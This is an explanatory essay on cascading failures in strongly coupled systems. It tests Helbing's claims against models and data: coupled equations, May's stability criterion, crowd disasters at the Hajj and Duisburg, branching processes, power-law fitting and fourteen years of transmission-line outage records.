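# Cascades in Strongly Coupled Systems: Amplification, Correlated Failure and Speed

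## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A cascade is a sequence of events in which earlier events cause later ones or make them more likely. Blackouts, epidemics and bank failures can all spread this way. Researchers in physics, engineering, ecology and economics study cascades mainly in strongly coupled systems, whose parts can seriously alter or impair how other parts work. Their research has led to the general claim that, in such systems, one failure can set off others, many parts can become unstable together, and the change can be too fast for people to understand or stop. The complexity scientist Dirk Helbing stated this claim concisely in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, a 2013 article in *Nature*.

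Two power lines can illustrate the basic mechanism. Suppose they feed a town, and each carries 60 megawatts but can carry 100. Lightning knocks out one line. The town still draws 120 megawatts, all of it now through the surviving line, which overloads and shuts down too, even though it had no fault of its own. If each line had been able to carry 130 megawatts, the town would have kept its power.

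*Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* (2016) extends the same rule to any number of lines. A line fails when its load exceeds its capacity, and the remaining lines take over its load in equal shares. This can cause more lines to fail, and the process stops when all the remaining lines can carry their loads or when no line is left. Equal shares are a simplification, because the flow of power in a real grid depends on the physics of the lines. A real cascade can also start with a single line. Helbing (2010), in *Systemic Risks in Society and Economics*, describes a European blackout that began when operators in northern Germany disconnected one line so that a ship could pass.

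The links that spread such a failure exist for good reasons. Cities once had separate electricity networks and joined them to share surplus power, which made electricity cheap. *Vulnerability Due to Interconnectivity*, a chapter of Albert-László Barabási's online textbook *Network Science*, points out that the same connections let a blown fuse in one place affect consumers far away.

### The basic vocabulary

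A network is a map of a system's parts, or components, and the direct interactions between them. Each component is a node, each interaction is a link, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. One of the standard examples in Network Science's *The Bridges of Königsberg* is a power grid with 4,941 plants and transformers as nodes and 6,594 cables as links, which gives an average degree of 2.67. If every node were linked to every other, there would be about 12 million cables. Researchers choose what to count as a node, and someone who studies overloads may prefer to treat the cables as the components, as in the example of the town.

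A component's state is its condition at a given moment. Many models allow only two states. Network Science's *Introduction* to network robustness, for example, describes a model in which each node is either healthy or failed. Coupling is any link through which the state of one component affects another component. Two coupled components are interdependent if each needs the other to work.

An equilibrium is a state the system stays in unless something disturbs it, and a perturbation is a small disturbance from inside or outside the system. After a perturbation, the system may return to its old equilibrium or settle into a new one, and the transition itself can do damage. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017) simulates the loss of one line in a grid. The flows on the other lines take time to settle, and more lines can overload and fail before they do. An engineer who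 checked only the flows before the loss and after they settled would miss these failures.

Feedback arises when two or more changing systems influence one another. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Positive feedback adds to a change, as in a bank run, where withdrawals weaken the bank and so prompt more withdrawals. With enough positive feedback, a system cannot stay in equilibrium.

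Control engineers put feedback into machines on purpose. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, describes any systems in a feedback relation as "strongly coupled", and says that feedback keeps aircraft and chemical plants steady but can also destabilise them. Strong mutual influence therefore does not by itself make a system dangerous, and much depends on which way the influence pushes.

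### Helbing's three properties

Helbing defines "strong" more narrowly. In his 2013 article, interactions are strong when the behaviour of some components may "seriously alter or impair the functionality or operation of other components". This definition is based on effects, with no numerical threshold, and it covers bank loans as well as power lines. Helbing then lists three properties as typical of strongly coupled systems.

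One item on the *Nature* list is that changes tend to be fast, and may be too fast for people to react or to learn how the system characteristically behaves. Reaction and learning are separate limits. A grid operator who understands overloads may still have too few minutes to act, and a regulator with months to act may not know how a new kind of market will respond. Helbing's *FuturICT* (2011), published two years earlier, has a longer list of this kind, but its statement about speed covers only strongly connected systems "with positive feedbacks". The *Nature* list omits that condition and softens "is faster" to "tend to be fast". The condition matters because negative feedback can also be strong, and it works against runaway change.

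In a cascade, one event triggers further events, so the original disturbance grows and the system becomes vulnerable to variations and random failures that it would otherwise absorb. Helbing adds that cascades come with "highly correlated transitions", in which many components pass from a stable to an unstable state and drive the whole system out of equilibrium. Transitions are correlated when components change together more often than they would if each changed independently.

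The list ends with extreme events, which tend to occur more often than a normal distribution predicts. The normal distribution is the bell curve that describes, for instance, the heights of adults. Under it, a value more than five standard deviations above the average should turn up about once in 3.5 million draws. Helbing's 2010 paper puts the stock-market crash of Black Monday, in October 1987, at 35 standard deviations. If market movements followed a normal distribution, the probability of a fall that large would be about 1 in 10 to the power of 268. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are much more common than the bell curve predicts. Black Monday is good evidence that market movements have heavy tails, but weaker evidence about their cause, because one crash is not enough to separate the effect of traders responding to each other from the effect of news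 that hit all of them at once.

### Risk, systemic risk and hyper-risk

Risk analysts often calculate a risk as the probability of a harmful event times the damage it would do. Helbing distinguishes this from systemic risk, which is the risk of linked failures that spread through a network of components, rather than statistically independent failures.

Consider two components, each with a 1% chance per year of breaking down on its own. If they are independent, both break down in the same year with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 years. If the failure of either always brings down the other, both fail with probability 1 − 0.99², which is about 2%, or once in 50 years. The coupling roughly doubles the expected number of component failures per year, from 0.02 to about 0.04, but makes the loss of the whole system 199 times as likely. An analyst who looked at each component separately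 would see that its failure rate had doubled but miss the much larger rise in the risk of losing both.

The possible damage in a network grows with the number of components, and Helbing notes that in principle it has no upper bound as the network grows. In Helbing's scheme, the risk is even higher when different kinds of network depend on each other, as electricity and communications do. Helbing calls this hyper-risk.

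Other writers define systemic risk differently. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018), in *Systemic Risks*, quote a widely used 2003 definition by Kaufman and Scott, which describes it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, with correlation among most or all of its parts as the evidence. This includes cases that Helbing's definition excludes, such as a heatwave that disables fifty transformers. Their failures are correlated because they share a cause, but no transformer has harmed another. Lucas and colleagues also require that the system provide something people urgently need, so the total breakdown of a car would not qualify, even if each broken part caused the next to fail.

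Helbing's definition is still in use. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists it beside Kaufman and Scott's, and *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner, 2026) stays close to it in describing system-wide cascading disruptions triggered by local events. Helbing's definition is also the more useful one for studying cascades, because it includes a mechanism that researchers can look for.

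### An argument with two simulations

*Nature* published Helbing's 2013 article as a Perspective, and he says in it that he aims to argue a case. Most of the evidence comes from other people's research. The article's own calculations are two simulations that illustrate the argument.

In one of Helbing's simulations, agents on a small network play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. Cooperation spreads at first as Helbing adds links at random, but it erodes once the links pass a certain density.

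The other follows an infection across a grid of 2,500 nodes, most of which have four neighbours. In each time step an infected node infects a given neighbour with probability 0.08 and, if there is money to treat it, recovers with probability 0.4. While the money lasts, a node stays infected for 2.5 steps on average and infects at most 4 × 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.8 others, so an outbreak tends to die out. But each recovery costs 80 units and each healthy node brings in one unit per step, so even a fully healthy population earns enough for only about 31 recoveries a step. If more nodes than that recover each step, the money runs down. Once it has gone, no node recovers and the infection spreads explosively.

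The explosion depends on the budget rule, which Helbing chose. The model illustrates well how a cascade can use up the resources that would have ended it. It contains no data from a real epidemic or economy, so it cannot show how common such a collapse is.

Helbing wrote the article after the 2008 financial crisis and also used it to call for a new field, "Global Systems Science", built on large amounts of data and on cooperation between the natural, engineering and social sciences. FuturICT, a research project he had promoted in 2011, was to supply the tools, including a "Living Earth Simulator" for testing policies before they were adopted. A pilot grant for FuturICT partly funded the work behind the article. This may help explain the alarmed tone of some passages, such as the one where Helbing asks whether humans have built a "global time bomb", but it does not count against the physics.

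Social scientists have raised a different objection. *Global governance dimensions of globally networked risks*, a later review, argues that research on such risks has consistently failed to draw on the wider social sciences, and that its recommendations rest on naive assumptions about how states and other actors behave. This objection concerns what governments should do about cascades and leaves open whether cascades happen as Helbing describes.

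### The claim as five premises

Taken apart, the claim comes to five premises:

1. Strong coupling lets the failure of one component cause the failure of others.
2. The effect can grow as it spreads.
3. Many components then change state together, and the system leaves its equilibrium.
4. This tends to happen fast.
5. People who cannot learn how the system behaves, or cannot react in time, cannot prevent the harm.

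Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because Helbing calls coupling strong when one component can impair another. Evidence is needed to show which real systems have this kind of coupling, and under what conditions.

Premise 2 is only that the effect *can* grow, so a single good example would establish it. How often the effect grows is harder to establish. Fialkowski and colleagues used tax records from 2015 to reconstruct Ecuador's supply network firm by firm and simulated failures in it. In the part of the network that handles crustaceans, losing one cargo-handling firm cut output by 6.5%, and losing another cut it by 0.2%. When both failed together, output fell by 35%, because customers could no longer replace one with the other. The most extreme pair in the national network did 257 times as much damage together as the two firms did separately. Yet of two million pairs drawn at random,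 only 0.14% did more than four times the sum of their separate damage, and for most pairs the damage just added up. Some pairs did less damage together than the sum, because their cascades hit the same firms. These are modelled failures in one country, but they suggest that large amplification is real but rare, and that it occurs in particular combinations that are hard to find by chance.

Evidence for premise 3 has to show that some failures caused others. A record of many components failing at the same time is not enough, because a common cause could explain it.

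The first three premises don't establish how fast a cascade spreads. A chain of bankruptcies in which each takes a year to cause the next is still a cascade, so premise 4 needs separate evidence for each system. Helbing concedes this in the 2013 article, warning that a destructive cascade may be slow and look nothing like an explosion, yet be hard to stop.

Premise 5 is the most open to objection. Helbing holds that a system can become uncontrollable even when the people in charge are skilled, have all the data and do their best. But a fuse installed long before a fault cuts off the circuit without anyone having to react. With protection of that sort in place, a cascade can be much too fast for people to react to and still do little harm. The premise therefore holds, at most, for systems that lack such protection or in which it fails.

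## When coupling is strong enough to make a system unstable

Helbing's definition of strong coupling does not specify a threshold at which coupling becomes dangerous. Instability provides one, which is the point at which small perturbations start to grow instead of dying away. Finding that point requires a narrower definition of coupling strength than Helbing's.

### Three meanings of strong coupling

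The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote about "tight" coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book on nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and other risky technologies. A tightly coupled system has no slack. Its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and operators have few substitutes for a missing part, material or person. If a nuclear reactor loses its cooling, for example, operators can't wait to respond, because the fuel keeps producing heat. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or it can wait a week.

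Perrow distinguished tight coupling from interactive complexity, in which parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. In his scheme, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. He expected the worst trouble in systems that are both, because complexity produces failures nobody foresaw and tight coupling leaves no time to stop them. The distinction matches the two limits in Helbing's statement about speed. The lack of slack in a tightly coupled system makes it hard to react, and complexity makes it hard to learn how the system behaves.

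Helbing's own definition requires only that one component may seriously impair another, for whatever reason. In a third sense, the strength of coupling is judged relative to damping, which is whatever pulls a disturbed component back to its equilibrium. Helbing also makes this comparison in the 2013 article, where he says amplification occurs when either the interactions become stronger than friction or impaired components damage others faster than they themselves recover.

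His infection simulation meets the second condition once the money for treatment runs out. Until then, the branching ratio (the average number of further failures each failure directly causes) stays below 1.

The three meanings can give different answers for the same system. Suppose a bakery stores no flour and buys from a single mill. When the mill stops, the bakery stops, so the coupling is tight for Perrow and strong for Helbing. But if the mill has plenty of other customers, the bakery's closure hardly affects it, so the damage does not feed back to make the mill's trouble worse.

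### Two components that push each other

The third meaning has the advantage that it can be turned into an equation. Let x and y measure how far two components are from their equilibrium, and let each push the other in the direction of its own deviation:

dx/dt = −x + cy

dy/dt = −y + cx

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term −x is the damping. Without coupling, a component's deviation shrinks at a rate equal to its size, so it halves every 0.69 units of time. The term cy is the push from the other component, and c is the strength of the coupling relative to the damping, which is 1.

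Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

d(x + y)/dt = (c − 1)(x + y)

d(x − y)/dt = −(1 + c)(x − y)

The sum x + y is the movement the components share, and the difference x − y is how far apart they are. When c is below 1, both shrink and the system returns to equilibrium. When c is above 1, the difference still shrinks but the sum grows exponentially. At c = 1, the push exactly matches the damping. This is the simplest form of Helbing's first condition.

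| Coupling c | Shared movement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves every 1.39 time units | halves every 0.46 |
| 0.9 | halves every 6.93 | halves every 0.36 |
| 1.2 | doubles every 3.47 | halves every 0.32 |
| 3 | doubles every 0.35 | halves every 0.17 |

Suppose a disturbance moves the first component to x = 1 and leaves the second at y = 0. With c = 3, one time unit later x = 3.70 and y = 3.69. The second component is now almost as far from equilibrium as the first, and both are displaced by almost four times the initial disturbance.

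Strong coupling therefore produces both correlation and speed. A larger c makes the difference between x and y vanish sooner and, beyond the threshold, makes their shared movement grow faster. The components can also be correlated when the system is stable. If independent random shocks of equal size keep hitting both, the correlation between x and y settles at exactly c, so at c = 0.9 they move almost in step even though no common cause acts on them.

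The shared movement fades or grows more slowly the closer c is to the threshold at c = 1. It takes five times as long to fade at c = 0.9 as at c = 0.5, and at c = 1 it never fades. Helbing calls this slow fading "slow relaxation" in his 2010 paper and counts it among the early warning signals of a sudden change. Growth is also slow just past the threshold. The shared movement takes 3.5 time units to grow a thousandfold at c = 3, about 35 at c = 1.2 and about 690 at c = 1.01. Helbing's statement that strongly coupled systems tend to change fast therefore describes this system well only when c is far above the threshold.

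Small changes to the equations show how much depends on the direction of the pushes:

- If x raises y but y lowers x, as prey feed predators and predators eat prey, the system swings back and forth, but its distance from equilibrium shrinks at rate 1 however large c is.
- If each component lowers the other, as two competitors might, the sum and the difference swap roles. Above c = 1 the system is unstable, but one component rises as the other falls.
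- If x pushes y and nothing pushes back, as with the mill and the bakery, the system is always stable. It can still amplify. With c = 10, a deviation of 1 in x carries y to about 3.7 before both return to equilibrium.

Strong coupling produces joint runaway when the components reinforce each other's deviations in the same direction. This requirement is stricter than Helbing's definition, and it excludes some real cascades because the equations describe only small deviations. A system can absorb every small deviation yet collapse after a large one. The two power lines that fed a town, for example, can absorb a little extra demand but not the loss of a line, so an engineer who tested only for linear stability would wrongly judge the town's supply safe. Helbing calls such systems metastable and notes that several small perturbations that coincide can have the same effect as one large one.

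### May's criterion for large systems

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked how the threshold changes when a system has many components. He supposed that each would return to equilibrium on its own at rate 1, and then linked them at random. For a large system he found that it is almost certainly stable if

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is above 1. S is the number of components, which in May's case were species. C is the connectance, the probability that any given component directly affects any given other. σ is the standard deviation of the strengths of these effects, which are as likely to be negative as positive and average zero.

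If S = 100 and C = 0.1, each component is directly influenced by about ten others, √(SC) is 3.16, and σ must stay below 0.316. A system with σ = 0.3 meets this condition, since σ√(SC) is 0.95. Adding twelve more components with the same C and σ raises σ√(SC) to just over 1, although no single link has become stronger.

The square root comes from cancellation. Ten random pushes, some up and some down, typically add up to about √10 times one push, not ten times. The full argument extends the sum and the difference in the two-component case to a system of S components, which has S such patterns of joint movement, each with its own growth rate, or eigenvalue. These rates can be complex numbers, with the real part giving the growth and the imaginary part the oscillation. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review, traces May's result to a theorem about large random matrices known as the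 circular law. The interactions alone would spread the growth rates over a disc of radius σ√(SC) around zero, and damping shifts the whole disc to the left by 1. If the radius is greater than 1, part of the disc still lies to the right of zero, and at least one pattern grows.

Most ecologists at the time believed that complexity made ecosystems stable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) presents May's model as a counterexample to that belief and as a null model, a baseline with no special structure to which real systems can be compared. On this reading, May showed that complexity alone does not bring stability, but not that real ecosystems are about to collapse.

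The obvious objection is that nature does not link species at random. When one animal eats another, the first gains and the second loses, so the signs of the two effects come in pairs. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how May's limit changes with the kind of pair. Applied to the same example, with S = 100, C = 0.1 and unit damping, their criteria give these limits:

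| How linked components affect each other | Criterion | Largest stable σ |
|---|---|---|
| One gains and the other loses | σ√(SC) < 2.75 | 0.87 |
| Signs are random | σ√(SC) < 1 | 0.32 |
| Some pairs both gain, others both lose | σ√(SC) < 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Both always gain | 0.80σ(S − 1)C < 1 | 0.13 |

The order is the same as in the two-component case. Pairs with opposite signs tolerate much stronger links because they contain negative feedback. Mutual benefit is the least safe arrangement in this example because a component that does badly harms every partner that relies on it. The effects all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling, and the criterion no longer contains a square root.

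Making a model ecosystem more realistic can make it more or less stable. In one set of simulations, Allesina and Tang looked for the largest system that was stable at least half the time. It had 26 species with random links and 148 with predator–prey pairs, but only 75 when they arranged those pairs by a standard model of who eats whom in a real food web.

May's three quantities have predicted stability less well in field data. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* compared 116 food webs and found no relation between stability and the number of species, the connectance or the spread of interaction strengths. A refined criterion that accounted for paired effects did not predict stability any better. Neutel and Thorne (2014), in *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles and the absence of a relation*, studied two Antarctic ecosystems in detail and then 21 other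 food webs. They could estimate stability from the strengths of the shortest predator–prey feedback loops, which mattered more than averages over the whole network.

Stability still depends on how interactions compare with damping. As Allesina and Tang point out, their criteria apply to any system of differential equations resting at an equilibrium, biological or not. But size, density and average interaction strength alone are not enough to judge stability. Helbing lists growing systems and denser networks among the common drivers of instability. May's criterion supports this claim where links are random, and the version for mutual benefit supports it more strongly. Still, someone who knows only that a market or a grid has gained members and links cannot tell whether it has moved closer to the threshold.

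### Crowds above a critical density

Traffic offers a mild example of such a threshold. Helbing describes an experiment in which Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and his colleagues had people drive around a circular track. The cars moved smoothly until one happened to slow down, and then a jam formed and travelled backwards around the track. Drivers take time to respond, so each has to brake harder than the one in front. Above a critical density of cars, this turns a tiny slowdown into a standstill, even though no driver wants to stop.

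A crowd becomes more dangerous when people are pressed together, because a push can then travel from one person to the next and combine with pushes from elsewhere. In a loose crowd, someone who gets bumped takes a step and regains balance, and the disturbance ends there. Coupling therefore depends on how tightly people are packed, and it can go from weak to strong within an hour even if the same people stay in the same square.

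Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen, in *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, analysed video of a fatal accident during the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage, on 12 January 2006. Pilgrims were crossing flat, open ground towards the 44-metre-wide entrance to the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca. Where the local density passed 6 people per square metre, the flow fell to a third or less. People kept arriving faster than others could leave, so the density rose further, in places to more than 10 people per square metre.

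In the video, smooth walking suddenly gave way to waves of stopping and starting around 11:53. Around 12:19 the crowd suddenly began to throw people about in all directions, a state the researchers call "crowd turbulence". Some stumbled, those behind could not stop, and each person who fell became an obstacle for others. The accident started about ten minutes after the turbulence began. Helbing and colleagues define "pressure" as density multiplied by the variance of people's speeds. It was a better guide to where and when the accident would happen than density alone, which was a poor one, and it was highest where the accident began. In 2005 people had moved in similar ways at the same place, but the pressure was lower and there was no accident.

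People had time to react to this disaster, since the flow had dropped below its critical level more than half an hour before people began to fall. Helbing describes the dynamics of crowd disasters as "slow, but deadly". But the danger was hard to recognise. The researchers noticed the two transitions only when they played the video at ten times normal speed.

On 24 July 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured at the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany. Visitors could enter and leave only through a tunnel and a ramp, and nothing separated the two flows. Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, reconstructed the afternoon from public documents and hundreds of videos. Police formed two cordons in the tunnel and one on the ramp to relieve a jam at the top of the ramp. Pressure from the crowd forced them to give up the tunnel cordons while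 the ramp cordon was still in place, and people then piled up on both sides of it. Crowd turbulence appeared from about 16:34, many people had fallen before 16:48, and the first reports of deaths came at 17:02.

The victims suffocated, and most of them lay between a staircase and the tunnel. Helbing and Mukerji attribute the pile-up of people to a domino effect. When someone falls and leaves a gap, the people around it are still pushed from behind but no longer have support in front, so they fall too. Videos show no stampede and only a few falls from a small height, contrary to early accounts that blamed a mass panic or people dropping from the staircase. The videos also show people in the crush calming others and offering them water.

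Helbing draws on this case when he says that people can die in a crowd even though nobody wants to harm anybody. The videos support his point about intentions, but one group did push aggressively through the crowd around 16:55, after others had already fallen. The organisers and the authorities also made a long series of mistakes, including obstacles on the ramp and a lack of working loudspeakers. An instability explains how ordinary jostling became lethal, but not why so many people were on that ramp.

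Helbing had suggested crowd turbulence as the cause soon after the disaster, so a test by other researchers is valuable. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, in four different years. More than 5,000 people fill a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide, and the average density climbs steadily to almost 6 people per square metre. At a density of 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, the crowd's behaviour changed sharply. Groups of hundreds of people began to move together in loops, with no signal to guide them. Each loop took about 18 seconds, which is much slower than any natural movement of the body. A group of that size can weigh over 10 tonnes, so no individual in it can resist the motion.

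Gu and colleagues then ran the same analysis on footage from Duisburg, where the density had reached 8 ± 1, and found the same kind of oscillation. This confirms that above a critical density a crowd starts to move as a body without anyone intending it. It also corrects Helbing's description of the motion as turbulent, since the motion is periodic. The figures from Mecca and Pamplona do not establish one universal threshold, because the Mecca figure is a local density and the Pamplona figure is an average over the square. In the Hajj videos, the highest local densities were about twice the average.

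In the new model, friction with the ground both restrains interactions and helps to drive the crowd's motion. The force with which people propel themselves keeps turning away from the direction in which the crowd is moving, the movement turns to follow it, and the group circles. The physical origin of this turning is still unclear, according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025).

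Pamplona has held its ceremony for over a century with no reported serious injuries, even though the crowd exceeds the threshold and reaches 9 people per square metre in places. Physics Today suggests that the side streets prevent such injuries by letting people escape when the crowd presses towards the edge of the square. The ramp in Duisburg had few such outlets. When the main route jammed, people had almost no alternative, which made the crowd tightly coupled in Perrow's sense as well.

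## How one failure leads to others, and how large the total grows

The simplest model of a cascade is the branching process, which ignores the system's physics and tracks only how many further failures each failure causes. Researchers used branching processes to model family trees, cosmic rays and epidemics long before anyone applied them to failures in engineered systems (Dobson and Carreras, 2010, *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*).

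### Counting failures by generation

Suppose one component fails. This first failure is generation 0, the failures it directly causes are generation 1, the failures those cause are generation 2, and so on. The cascade ends when a generation has no failures, and its size is the total number of failures, including the first. Each failure is the "parent" of the failures it directly causes, its "children". In this model, every failure produces children independently of the others and with the same probabilities. The average number of children per failure is the branching ratio, λ.

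If λ is 0.5, one initial failure leads on average to 0.5 failures in generation 1, 0.25 in generation 2 and 0.125 in generation 3. For any λ below 1, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The average alone does not show how much cascades vary. For that, the model also needs the probabilities of zero, one, two or more children. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, use the Poisson distribution, which fits when a failure could bring down any of a great many components but has only a small chance of affecting each. A parent then has no children with probability e^(−λ), and the total equals n with probability e^(−λn)(λn)^(n−1)/n!, a formula known as the Borel distribution. It gives these results for cascades that start with one failure:

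| λ | Average total | Standard deviation | Chance that nothing follows | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | about 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% | 7.1% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 37% | 8.0% |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the average total tenfold. But 100 individual failures would directly cause about 90 others in the first system and 99 in the second, a difference an observer could easily miss.

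At λ = 1, each failure causes one more on average. Every cascade still dies out, but some grow so large that the average total is infinite. For large n, the chance of exactly n failures is close to 0.4/n^(3/2). This is a power law with exponent 3/2, so there is no size beyond which cascades suddenly become rare. A total of 10,000 or more is a tenth as likely as a total of 100 or more.

Above λ = 1, a cascade may never stop. Let s be the probability that a cascade dies out when it starts from one failure. It dies out only if the cascade started by each child also dies out, and for Poisson offspring this condition becomes

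s = e^(λ(s − 1))

With λ = 1.5, the solution is s ≈ 0.42, so the cascade grows without limit with probability about 0.58. Cascades that die out are short, averaging 2.7 failures. A real system has a limited number of components, so growth "without limit" means that the cascade continues until much of the system has failed.

Outcomes then fall into two groups, very small and very large, and the average lies between them, where few cascades end. Burkholz, Herrmann and Schweitzer (2018), in *Explicit size distributions of failure cascades redefine systemic risk on finite networks*, found the same split in other cascade models, in networks of up to ten million nodes. A star-shaped network, where a single hub connects all the other nodes, illustrates why. The hub survives small cascades, but if it fails, many of the other nodes fail too.

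### Extreme events and missing averages

Helbing claimed that strongly coupled systems produce more extreme events than a normal distribution predicts. The branching process supports this, even when λ is well below 1. When λ is 0.9, a total of 160 failures is five standard deviations above the average, and about one cascade in 130 is at least that large. Under a normal distribution, it would be one in 3.5 million. When λ is 0.5, five standard deviations above the average is a total of only 12, and again about one cascade in 130 reaches it. A system can therefore produce more extreme events than a normal distribution predicts even when its cascades are harmless. Cascades become large in absolute terms only when λ is close to 1 or above it.

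A power law can also make the average cascade size infinite. Many researchers describe power laws by the tail index, the exponent for the chance of *exceeding* a given size, which is one less than the exponent for the chance of a given size. At λ = 1, the tail index is 1/2, so each tenfold increase in size makes cascades about 3.2 times rarer. Because they are also ten times larger, cascades in each tenfold range add about 3.2 times as much to the average as those in the range below, and the sum grows without limit. The same reasoning shows that the average is finite only if the tail index is above 1, and the standard deviation only if it is above 2.

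In a finite system both are finite, but they may be useless in practice. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a paper on power cuts, notes that the largest event dominates the sum of a heavy-tailed sample, and that the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet. An average over past years depends mostly on whether those years included a very large event.

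A distribution without a finite average still has definite probabilities, so Helbing goes too far when he argues that if one system's outputs have no finite average and feed into a second system, nobody could predict or control the outcome in the second, even with all the data in the world. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied five US electricity distributors and found tail indices between 0.73 and 1.47 for the cost of large outage events, with four of the five at or below 1. Those four would need at least a hundred times as many events to estimate the average cost of a large event as precisely as the average of its logarithm. But 6 to 17 years of records were enough to estimate how often costs exceed a chosen level and how steeply the tail falls. A company can use these estimates to decide how often it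 is willing to face an event above a given size, even though it cannot say what a large event costs on average.

### Testing for a power law

Researchers have often identified power laws by eye. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and its slope gives the exponent. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that fitting such a line can give the wrong exponent. They generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted a straight line to the histogram. The line gave an exponent between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on how they drew the histogram. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the exponent that makes the data most probable, came within 0.01 of the true value when they used the version of the method suited to the data.

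Even a good estimate of the exponent does not show that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent and the smallest size above which the power law applies.
2. Test the fit, and reject the power law unless the p-value is above 0.1. (A low p-value means that a true power law would rarely produce data that fit so poorly.)
3. Compare the power law with other skewed distributions, which may fit as well or better.

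"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" tested 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws. Some were consistent with a power law, but the tests ruled it out for others.

Blackouts are a standard example, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) reports that early work on North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 found exponents between 1.3 and 2.0 for the energy that customers did not receive. This range includes 3/2, the exponent of a branching process at λ = 1, which could suggest that power grids operate at that threshold. However, *powerlaw* (2013), which describes software for testing power-law fits, uses the number of people affected by US blackouts between 1984 and 2002 as its example of data that a power law fits poorly.

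Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, offer a rival explanation for the heavy tail. They argue that it comes from the sizes of cities, which are also heavy-tailed. When enough lines fail, a grid breaks into islands, and an island with too little generation has to cut off customers. The number of people without power then depends mostly on the largest city in the island. In US data, they found similar tail indices for blackouts and cities, both above 1. A branching process at λ = 1 would give 1/2. In their simulations of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved only one disconnection, whereas a branching process near the threshold would produce a large blackout through many small steps.

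This explanation still involves cascades, because line failures have to split the grid before the size of a city can matter. But it means that the number of customers affected is poor evidence about λ. The number of failed lines is a more direct test.

### Fourteen years of line outages

*Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2016) counts outages in 14 years of records from a North American utility, beginning in January 1999. The records include 10,942 automatic outages on a network of 614 lines. In an automatic outage, equipment disconnects a line without a planned decision by the operator. Most of these outages cause no blackout, because a grid has spare lines.

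The records give the minute at which each outage began, but not which outage caused which. Dobson and colleagues therefore grouped the outages by time. A gap of an hour or more between outages starts a new cascade, because operators usually finish their response within an hour. Within a cascade, a gap of more than one minute starts a new generation, because automatic protection usually finishes operating within a minute. In an example with altered names and times, lines go out at 15:22, 15:25, 15:27, 15:37 (two lines), 15:49 and 15:57. Under this rule, these seven outages form one cascade with six generations.

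The rule produced 6,687 cascades, but 84% had only one generation, meaning they did not spread. Leaving these out would make grids look much more fragile than they are. Cascading still made large events much more common. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, found that 0.2% of cascades began with more than five outages, but 2.7% had more than five by the end.

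The failures also travelled far. Of the 2,426 steps from one generation to the next, 23% were repeat outages of the same line, 17% went to a neighbouring line, and the other 60% went to lines that were not neighbours. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles, measured along the network, and an eighth covered more than 400. When a line is lost, power reroutes over the whole grid, so the next line to fail need not be close to the last. Dobson and colleagues conclude that models in which failures pass only between neighbours are inconsistent with these data.

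Dividing the number of outages in later generations by the total number of outages gives λ = 0.28, far below 1. On average, an initial outage and the outages that followed from it totaled about 1.4.

Some of the outages that the rule counts as children may be unrelated to their supposed parents. To test how much chance contributes, Dobson and colleagues gave the same outages random times over the 14 years. The number of cascades rose to 9,956 and λ fell from 0.28 to 0.08, which shows that the real outages cluster in time much more than independent ones would. They also estimated that about 4% of all outages were independent but fell within a cascade by coincidence.

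But clustering does not prove that one outage caused the next, because a storm can bring down many lines within an hour. Assigning the outages random times breaks up clusters caused by storms as well as those caused by real cascades. Dobson and colleagues matched the outages with weather records in 2017 and found that a line failed at an average rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise. If a storm covered all 614 lines and the failures were independent, the chance of another outage within the next hour would still be 43%, compared with 7% in calm weather. Real storms cover only part of a network, but the grouping rule will still count some of their damage as spreading.

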